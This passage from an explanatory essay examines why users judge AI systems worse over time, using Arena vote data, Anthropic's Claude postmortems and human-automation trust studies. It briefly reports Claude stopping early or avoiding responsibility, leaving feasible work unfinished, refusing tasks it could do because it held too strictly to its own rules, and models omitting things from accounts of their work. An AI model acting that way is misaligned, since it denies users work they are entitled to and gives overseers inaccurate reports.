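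| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
| --- | --- |
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
| Easy English prompts with a single answer | 1.30 points |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 points |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |
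| Each voter's first vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 points |

A company can change the instructions or settings around a frozen model, which would often change the length of its answers. Among models whose answers stayed the same length, the rise was smaller but did not disappear. It also continued between changes to the site's design. A jump in the last week, when the site suddenly became busier, had little effect on the result. Without that week, the rise was 1.56 points a month.

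The rows for the same voter show that the rise wasn't just due to enthusiasts leaving and skeptics arriving. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, which suggests that they had formed their standards elsewhere, probably by using other AI systems. The change on Arena was gradual. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, whereas estimates of reliability in the vessel experiments dropped right after an error.

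The hardest alternative to rule out is that people asked harder questions. This could happen even with the same voter and the same pair, because people ask more of AI once they have learned what it can do. Controlling for the recorded features of the prompts and conversations, including language and seven labels of difficulty, lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. But the log doesn't contain the prompts, and these features explained just 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. The rise on easy prompts is better evidence against this explanation, because easy prompts leave less room for the questions to get harder.

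The log also identifies voters by network address. It can count everyone in an office as one voter, and a person whose address changes as a new voter, so the last three rows of the table match their labels only approximately. Only 6% of the addresses appeared over a month or more, but they accounted for 29% of the votes.

The votes also cannot show whether people raised their standards or became better at noticing flaws. Either change would make them harder to satisfy. Noticing more flaws could bring perceived reliability closer to actual reliability, whereas raising standards changes what counts as a good answer. Someone with higher standards might think a model is right as often as ever and still find its answers too shallow.

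The data end in August 2024 and come from Arena visitors, who chose to spend time comparing AI models. Ordinary users' standards today could be rising faster, more slowly or not at all. Still, the study is strong evidence that complaints can increase while a model stays the same.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but that Anthropic had now confirmed a real decline lasting 56.5 hours.

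That was only part of the problem. On September 9, in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, the company described two bugs and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, gave a full account:

| Fault | Dates | What it affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts | August 5 to September 18, with fixes from September 4 | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
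| Misconfigured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | August 25 to September 2 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A bug sometimes removed the most probable next piece of text from consideration | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The first fault became much more common on August 29, when a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one misdirected message. Even a small share of misdirected requests can affect many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misdirected, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected. In practice the errors were not independent, because the system tended to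 send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got many poor answers in a row while others got none.

The third fault was a side effect of a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic had worked around a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text. The following August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable pieces. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on unrelated details such as which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

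### Why the tests missed what users noticed

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The tests were also noisy. If a test has 1,000 tasks and Claude normally completes 80% of them, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of those failed, the score would fall by only 0.64 points.

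A larger test might not have found the first fault either, because that fault was in how live requests were routed. Anthropic ran regular evaluations but did not run them continuously on the systems that served its users, and said it would start doing so. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

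An average over all requests is a poor way to find a fault concentrated in a few of them. The affected users were better placed to notice it because they saw many bad answers close together, on their own work. They were right that there was a problem, although they couldn't tell how common it was.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second case involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in that software. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through the company's programming interface (API).

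On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic changed it back to high on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change that should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn of that session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its approach, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes this also used up people's usage limits faster. It fixed the bug on April 10.

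On April 16, the company told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions one line at a time, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Unlike the 2025 report, this one did not give the share of users or requests affected.

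Testing failed to prevent the three problems for different reasons. Tests had found medium effort slightly worse, so the first change was a misjudgment of how much users would mind. The second fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and even when they tested public builds, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The tests of the third change were too narrow and may also have been too small. If the 3% fall was from 80% to 77%, engineers would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

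### The users' evidence and the company's replies

Some users had measured the decline themselves. The best-known analysis is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). News reports credit it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who published it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Claude itself wrote the text from logs of 6,852 sessions.

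The main finding was that Claude was editing code without reading it first more often than before. It read 6.6 files per edit from January 30 to February 12, 2.8 from then until March 7, and 2.0 over the next two weeks. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that these symptoms align closely with the three causes Anthropic found. They do, but most of the drop in reading came before March 4, when Anthropic made the first of its three changes. Cherny's reply offers another possible cause, the February 9 release of Opus 4.6, a new model that set the length of its own reasoning. The user's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more across ten projects in March, and different tasks can need different amounts of reading.

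The user blamed the decline on a change that removed Claude's reasoning from the logs between March 5 and March 12. Cherny replied that this change hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. But the default effort had gone down in the same week. The user may have noticed a real decline and attributed it to the wrong change because that change was the one visible in the logs.

One of the weakest figures, though also one of the most striking, comes from a user's script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility 173 times after March 8 and never before. The user wrote the script in response to such incidents, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script wasn't running yet.

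Cherny's reply, posted around April 6, explained the two changes to how long Claude reasons and advised people who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting. The reply was accurate about the settings, and the company had used a dialog box to tell users about the new default. But the bug that deleted old reasoning was still active, and a higher setting presumably could not fix it. The person who had collected the logs answered that the problems continued at maximum effort.

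Other evidence that users and journalists cited was poor. Techzine describes a benchmark result that seemed to confirm a decline, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two scores being compared came from different sets of tasks, and that there was little change on the tasks they shared. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm Veracode found that Anthropic's newest model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older models. The models were about equally bad at this, so the result is not evidence of a recent decline.

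### Whether the reports restored trust

Anthropic wrote both reports about failures in its own product, and outsiders can't check most of the details. It had reasons to prefer honest mistakes as the explanation. Many users suspected that it was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save money. The company denied this in both reports, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Cost and quality are hard to separate here, because medium effort uses less computing power as well as less time.

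On the other hand, in the reports Anthropic admits embarrassing errors, gives dates and mechanisms, and explains symptoms that users had already described. The reports are probably right about these faults, but that doesn't rule out others, and the drop in reading during February remains a reason for doubt. InfoQ also mentions a user who found the instruction about short answers still in place after Anthropic said it had removed it.

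The April report does not seem to have restored much trust at first. Nolan found that it did little to calm customers, some of whom had already canceled. Several said they felt "gaslit" because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong. One appreciated the report but did not believe all the problems were fixed. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that users needed information during the decline, rather than an explanation that came about seven weeks after it began.

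These reactions come from people who chose to comment in public and who may be unusually angry. A survey of the same users before and after the report would be much better evidence. Even then, a failure to restore trust wouldn't show the report was useless, since laboratory studies also find that messages work less well after repeated errors.

Later events make the effect of the reports harder to isolate. Anthropic wrote in April that it never intentionally degrades its models, but in June 2026 it released Fable 5 with hidden limits on requests about building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. The company estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, and it abandoned them on June 10, after two days. Even so, users could no longer dismiss the idea that a bad answer was deliberate.

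In November, some users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work, which the company denied. Its spokesperson Edwin Arbus said that Claude was sometimes too cautious on long tasks and followed its own rules so strictly that it refused to do things it could do, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). The article also reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-complexity sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The users seem to have been right that work was being left unfinished, even if Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage it.

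Part of the users' evidence that Claude had got worse was that it admitted to mistakes when they confronted it. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, objected that chatbots nearly always apologize, so these admissions prove nothing. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that he still thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI.

### How to tell a worse system from a higher standard

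The most direct method is to judge old and new outputs together. Suppose the pipe factory has saved 500 of the reports that its agent wrote in January, when inspectors found 80% of them acceptable. In June, the inspectors complain that the agent has got worse. The factory gives the agent the same 500 batches again, mixes the new reports with the old ones, removes the dates and asks the inspectors to judge them all:

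| | Acceptable in January | Acceptable in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from January | 80% | 72% |
| New reports on the same batches | | 70% |

The January reports haven't changed, so the fall from 80% to 72% comes from the inspectors. Only the remaining 2 points can come from the agent:

70% − 80% = (72% − 80%) + (70% − 72%) = −8 points − 2 points

With 500 reports of each kind, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The inspectors would then be complaining mostly because their own standard had risen. If they had instead accepted 80% of the old reports and 70% of the new ones, the complaint would be due to the agent's reports getting worse.

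An old version of the system that the factory keeps running can also serve as a frozen reference. Chen and colleagues showed that this can work on a large scale. Of 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 seemed to get significantly worse when the researchers looked at the pairs that included each model. They then estimated the general change in voting from pairs without that model and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This correction removes any change that affects all the models alike, including harder prompts, so it can't show why the votes changed. Saved answers to saved prompts are a stricter reference, because the task stays the same too.

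The corrected figure shouldn't replace the uncorrected one. If the inspectors now need more detailed reports, an agent whose reports haven't changed since January has become less useful to them.

It also helps to ask the inspectors which of two reports on the same batch is better, without telling them which is new. They don't have to remember a standard to do this, and if the agent hasn't changed, they should prefer the new report about half the time. Hiding the dates matters because an inspector who has heard that the agent got worse will look harder for flaws in the new reports.

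If neither comparison shows a change, the test may have missed the fault. The new reports have to come from the live system, with the same software, settings and type of account that the inspectors use. Sending the same tasks through Claude Code and directly to the model in March 2026 could have shown that the problem lay in the software between them. But the bug that deleted old reasoning would have appeared only in test sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Rare faults take many attempts to find. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, testers need 373 separate requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Where later messages in a session tend to go to the same server, each attempt should be a new session.

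The last step is to find the cause, which requires a record of what changed and when. The record should cover new models, default settings, hidden instructions and how requests are routed. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists changes to Claude Code by version and date, but users' own logs matter too. Claude Code deletes its session logs after a few weeks by default, so most people who complained in April had only their memories of January for comparison.

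A change that coincides with complaints is only a possible cause until someone reverses it and sees whether the problem goes away. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a user whose coding software kept cutting off long answers went back to the previous version, and the problem disappeared. It returned when the user reinstalled the update and disappeared again after a second downgrade, with the same model and prompts throughout. Users can run this test on software on their own computers, but only the company can reverse changes on its servers.

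## Designing systems whose reliability is judged correctly

Designers choose much of what users learn about a system, from the figures on the screen to the notice after a fault. Some designers want users to think the system is reliable so that they will use it, while others want users to judge its reliability accurately, even if they then use it less.

### Raising trust or making it accurate

The case for raising trust is that people can do harm by relying too little on a system. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) points out that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so the operator and the alarm together are worse at telling real problems from harmless ones than the alarm would be alone. Underuse can also put lives at risk. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate by the research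 organization RAND that military convoys in which unmanned trucks follow a manned one would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk, but this benefit depends on soldiers being willing to work with the trucks.

Konaev and colleagues found that American defense research mostly tries to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and robustness. They consider this necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on the person. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. According to Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025), the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy includes a tenet called "Warfighter Trust," which calls for testing and monitoring so that systems are trustworthy as well as trusted.

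People need to judge a system's reliability accurately because those who overestimate it follow its mistakes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that designers should guard against over-reliance first. A community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing. If she accepts a wrong answer, a patient may be harmed. This argument is persuasive where the fallback is good, but weaker where unaided people make more mistakes than the system, because rejecting correct advice then does harm too.

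The two aims lead to the same design when a system is good and people underrate it. They conflict when it is poor, and many systems are good at one task and poor at another. Suppose the pipe factory gives the weld program a more polished display, which raises the inspector's estimates by ten points without changing the program:

| | Inspector alone | Program | Her estimate of the program, old display | Her estimate, new display |
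| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 ordinary welds | 97% | 99% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 unusual welds | 85% | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With the old display, she thinks she is better than the program at both kinds of weld, so she judges them all herself and gets 95.8% right. With the new one, she thinks the program is better at both, so she accepts every mark and gets 95.1% right. She gets 18 more ordinary welds right but 25 more unusual ones wrong. A designer who wanted her to trust the program more has succeeded, but the factory's results are slightly worse. If her estimates had been accurate, she would have got 97.6% right.

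Features that make a system pleasant to use can also lead people to over-rely on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists frictionless interfaces among the causes, because they suggest that checking is unnecessary.

### Insight or a track record

A designer who wants accurate judgments still has to decide what people should base them on. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) compares two answers from philosophy. One is transparency, meaning insight into how the system produces its outputs. The other is computational reliabilism, which Durán helped develop. It holds that people can be justified in believing a system's outputs without seeing inside it if the process that produces them is reliable.

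Their example of transparency is a method that measures how much each input affected a result. A system classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 are in that class. The method showed that his marital status, relationship and education had mattered most, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin, as one might suspect.

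Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to relying on such reports. The tool that explains the system could be wrong or biased, so someone has to check it, perhaps with another tool that also needs checking. They call this the transparency regress. They also object that seeing how a system reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. For example, one published system classified people as criminals or non-criminals from face photographs. Knowing which facial features it used would not give anyone a reason to believe its classifications.

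Computational reliabilism looks for evidence of three kinds:

- Technical performance: how well the system does in tests, and whether the tests suit its purpose.
- Scientific practice: whether its design and data draw on sound theories and findings.
- Scrutiny by others: whether its outputs survive debate and independent testing.

The drug baricitinib illustrates the third. An AI system from BenevolentAI identified it as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then reported that the drug increased herpes infections in some groups of patients, and the team using the system advised caution for those patients.

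One problem with this view is that it calls an algorithm reliable if it gives scientifically valid outputs more often than not. By that standard, the weld program is reliable on unusual welds, where it is right 60% of the time and the inspector does much better without it. A designer therefore has to give the actual rate. Durán and Pozzi also worry about rare but grave failures, such as a generally accurate system that tells one cancer patient she is healthy. If such a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. Another problem is that when only a few kinds of evidence are available, each can be given too much weight.

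A track record seems a more basic reason to trust a system than an understanding of how it works, because it can also end the regress of needing one tool to explain another. If inspectors who see the program's highlights catch more wrong marks than inspectors who don't, the highlights are useful, and nobody needs a further tool to explain them. But a track record covers only the conditions that were tested. Someone who knows that the program finds cracks by their shadows can predict trouble when the factory changes its lamps, before any results show it.

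### The argument against aiming for calibration

In October 2026, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol argued in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration to far more problems than it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was accurate, but that is little evidence of whether she decided well.

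The argument rests on a distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where they are not. Benk and Sokol say that calibration makes three assumptions that often fail in large worlds:

- Someone can establish whether the system's output was correct.
- The standard for judging it stays the same, although an AI system can change what its user believes or wants.
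- The goals and options are already settled, so the user has only to accept or reject a recommendation.

They add that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked somebody with more experience. They would rather have AI help at a higher level, by working out people's goals and how to decide.

One reply is that calibration needs a better mathematical definition. Benk and Sokol discuss work by Guo and colleagues, who define good reliance by comparison with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Benk and Sokol answer that this definition works only once the decision problem is settled, and they dispute the assumption that it is.

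A better reply is that their own example partly supports stating a system's scope. Measured reliability always refers to a stated set of tasks, and the tool's task was to compare distances. If the hiker had known that it ignored shelter, she could have checked for shelter separately. Large decisions usually contain smaller questions that do have answers, such as the length of a path, and people need to know how reliable the system is on each and which ones it leaves out.

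This answers only part of the critique. Checking a weld is a well-defined problem, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such problems. But no test can produce a reliability percentage for a question like "which path is best for me?", and an assistant that changes its user's goals also changes the standard for judging its advice. For such questions, designers should be honest with users that no measurement exists.

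### Telling users that their trust is wrong

The most direct way to correct people's trust might be to tell them when it is wrong. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from Loft's group at the University of Western Australia, tested this with the same kind of vehicle missions as the group's transparency experiments. Every participant used both a more transparent display and a less transparent one. Some also got feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

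The more transparent display improved accuracy and decision time, reduced perceived workload, and raised trust. The feedback did not add to these benefits or help people use the advice more accurately.

A likely reason is that people learned from the feedback to be careful, but not where. An inspector who learns that she trusts the weld program too much still doesn't know which marks to doubt. Feedback such as "you accepted nine of the last ten wrong marks on repairs" might work better, but this experiment didn't test anything so specific.

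General lessons about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites an experiment in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### Asking users for corrections

Many systems ask users to correct their output when it is wrong. This can improve the system, but it also makes people spend more time on its errors. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on how giving corrections affects people's estimates of a system's accuracy. The system's actual accuracy stayed at 80% whatever participants did.

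In the first, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Half were told nothing about updates. The other half were led to believe the system was learning from their answers, with a 45-second pause between rounds to make this convincing.

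After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. On average, their estimates dropped from the first round to the third. Participants who corrected the boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than the others did. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference.

The paper's abstract says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, a stronger claim than this experiment supports. The difference in estimated accuracy between the two kinds of feedback narrowly missed significance (p = 0.050), and the difference in trust was not significant. An earlier study by the same researchers found both effects, but two of the four groups in the new analysis are made up of participants from that study, so the new analysis is not an independent replication.

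The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, used extracts from history and computer science textbooks. The system named the subject of each extract and listed the five words that most influenced its choice. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject, and some also chose better words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on estimated accuracy or trust. Estimates tended to rise over the three rounds in all groups, although the system's accuracy stayed at 80%.

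Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an obvious mistake draws attention to the system's faults, while choosing relevant words feels more like teaching it one's own way of thinking. This can't fully explain why the estimates rose, because they also rose among people who gave no feedback. The word lists may have made the system seem more sensible.

Sessions took an average of 11 minutes for the 90 images, and 19 and 24 minutes for the 45 extracts. These averages cover all the groups, so they don't show how much time the corrections added. A designer who needs users to make corrections could show a running record next to the correction tool, such as "72 of the last 90 were right", so that users don't have to judge reliability from the errors they remember. None of the experiments tested such a record, so this suggestion is an inference.

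### Training people with failures

Training can include deliberate failures, so that people don't see their first one during real use. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

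The study took two four-hour sessions. In the first, students learned to find and fix faults by hand. In the second, they practiced with the aid for three 20-minute periods and then used it in a 100-minute main test. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, it missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the main test, it missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

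| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Participants who had seen misses in practice did much better on the first miss in the test. By the second, the other group had almost caught up, presumably because they had learned from the first. The advantage therefore lasted for only one failure, but in a spacecraft or a hospital, a single failure may do serious harm. The groups were very small, with 80% representing eight people out of ten and 18.2% representing two out of eleven.

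The training did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis, which 74% of them followed, at about the same rate in both groups. Most of these students had not looked at all the information needed to check it, but a fifth had seen all the evidence against it and still followed it. An earlier experiment by Manzey's group found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function.

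Both groups practiced for an hour, so including failures added no training time. The group that practiced with failures later did about a third more checking during quiet periods. This extra checking is worthwhile if the aid misses faults fairly often, but less so if it almost never does.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following a faulty aid, and that both experts and beginners do so. This is compatible with the results above, in which training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it and left another unchanged.

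### A specification for one assistant

Suppose the pipe factory is ordering an assistant that marks welds and writes a report on each day's batches. Its designers want inspectors to judge it as reliable as it is. They could specify five parts:

| Part | Example of what inspectors see | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance by type of task | "Ordinary welds: 99% right. Unusual welds: 60%. Plastic pipe: never tested." | Some experimental support |
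| Signal for unusual cases | "Unusual weld. Please judge this one yourself." | Mixed experimental results |
| Report of what was not done | "80 batches checked in full. 20 checked in part because a photograph was missing." | Inference |
| Error notice | The cause, the welds affected, the fix and the result of a retest | Experiments on explanations; the rest is inference |
| Check on users' estimates | "Of the next 100 unusual welds, how many will the assistant mark correctly?" | Inference, using a question from experiments |

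#### Performance by type of task

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* says that people need to predict how an aid will perform under different conditions. The best test of giving them this information is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). The study recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews or to classify satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus notes on the kinds of case where the AI was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The notes appeared on 10 of the 30 cases.

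People with the notes did significantly better on reviews and birds than people working alone, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate. They did not do significantly better on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. The study had about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But everyone with the AI had heard that it was 90% accurate when it was right on 73% of the cases, so the notes may have helped partly by correcting a false claim.

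Designers shouldn't leave inspectors to work out the AI's weak spots alone. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that only half the participants in an earlier study correctly described where an AI did much better or worse than people. Reliability figures also need to be based on enough tests. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points after 100 test welds and 3 after 1,000.

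#### A signal for unusual cases

An imperfect signal can still be useful. Suppose it appears on 90% of unusual welds and, by mistake, on 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 welds, it flags 135. The program is right on 73% of those and the inspector on 89%, so she should judge them herself. The program is right on 98.5% of the other 865, so she should accept its marks there. Together they get 97.3% right, close to the 97.6% they would reach with a perfect signal, and she examines fewer than one weld in seven.

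That calculation assumes the inspector follows the signal. Confidence ratings helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study but not the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study, where the ratings separated good advice from bad less sharply. The signal should therefore appear only where inspectors do better than the program, and should indicate what action to take.

#### What was not done, and what went wrong

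Language models sometimes leave things out when they describe their own work, and the report of unfinished work addresses this. Ordinary software should count the missing photographs from the file records, so that the report doesn't depend on the model to mention them. This recommendation is inferred from the failures, and no experiment described here has compared reports with and without a list of unfinished work.

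An error notice could read: "From June 3 to 5, glare from a new lamp affected line 2. The assistant marked 400 welds there and got 60 wrong. We have moved the lamp. In a retest of 400 welds, it got 19 wrong." Explaining only the cause can raise trust in good and bad systems alike, as the soldier studies found. The counts give inspectors a reason to change their estimate of the assistant's reliability by the right amount, and the dates tell them which welds to examine again. Cabrera and colleagues suggest a similar step after an update, when new figures for each type of case could replace the old ones.

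#### Comparing estimates with results

Every few months, the factory could ask inspectors to estimate the program's reliability separately for ordinary and unusual welds, and have a second inspector judge a random sample without seeing the program's marks. Asking people whether they trust the program the right amount, as in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, can't replace these checks. The factory can also save a set of welds as a fixed reference.

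Separate estimates for ordinary and unusual welds matter because an average can hide a serious mistake. Suppose inspectors think the program is right on 90% of ordinary welds and 88% of unusual ones. Weighted by how often each type occurs, their overall estimate is 89.8%, about five points below the true 95.1%. The factory might conclude that they trust the program too little and try to raise their confidence. But with these estimates, an inspector who knows her own accuracy would judge the ordinary welds herself and accept the program's marks on the unusual ones, when she should do the opposite. She would get 93.3% right, worse than she or the program would do alone. The factory should correct both estimates, starting by showing inspectors the program's record on unusual welds.
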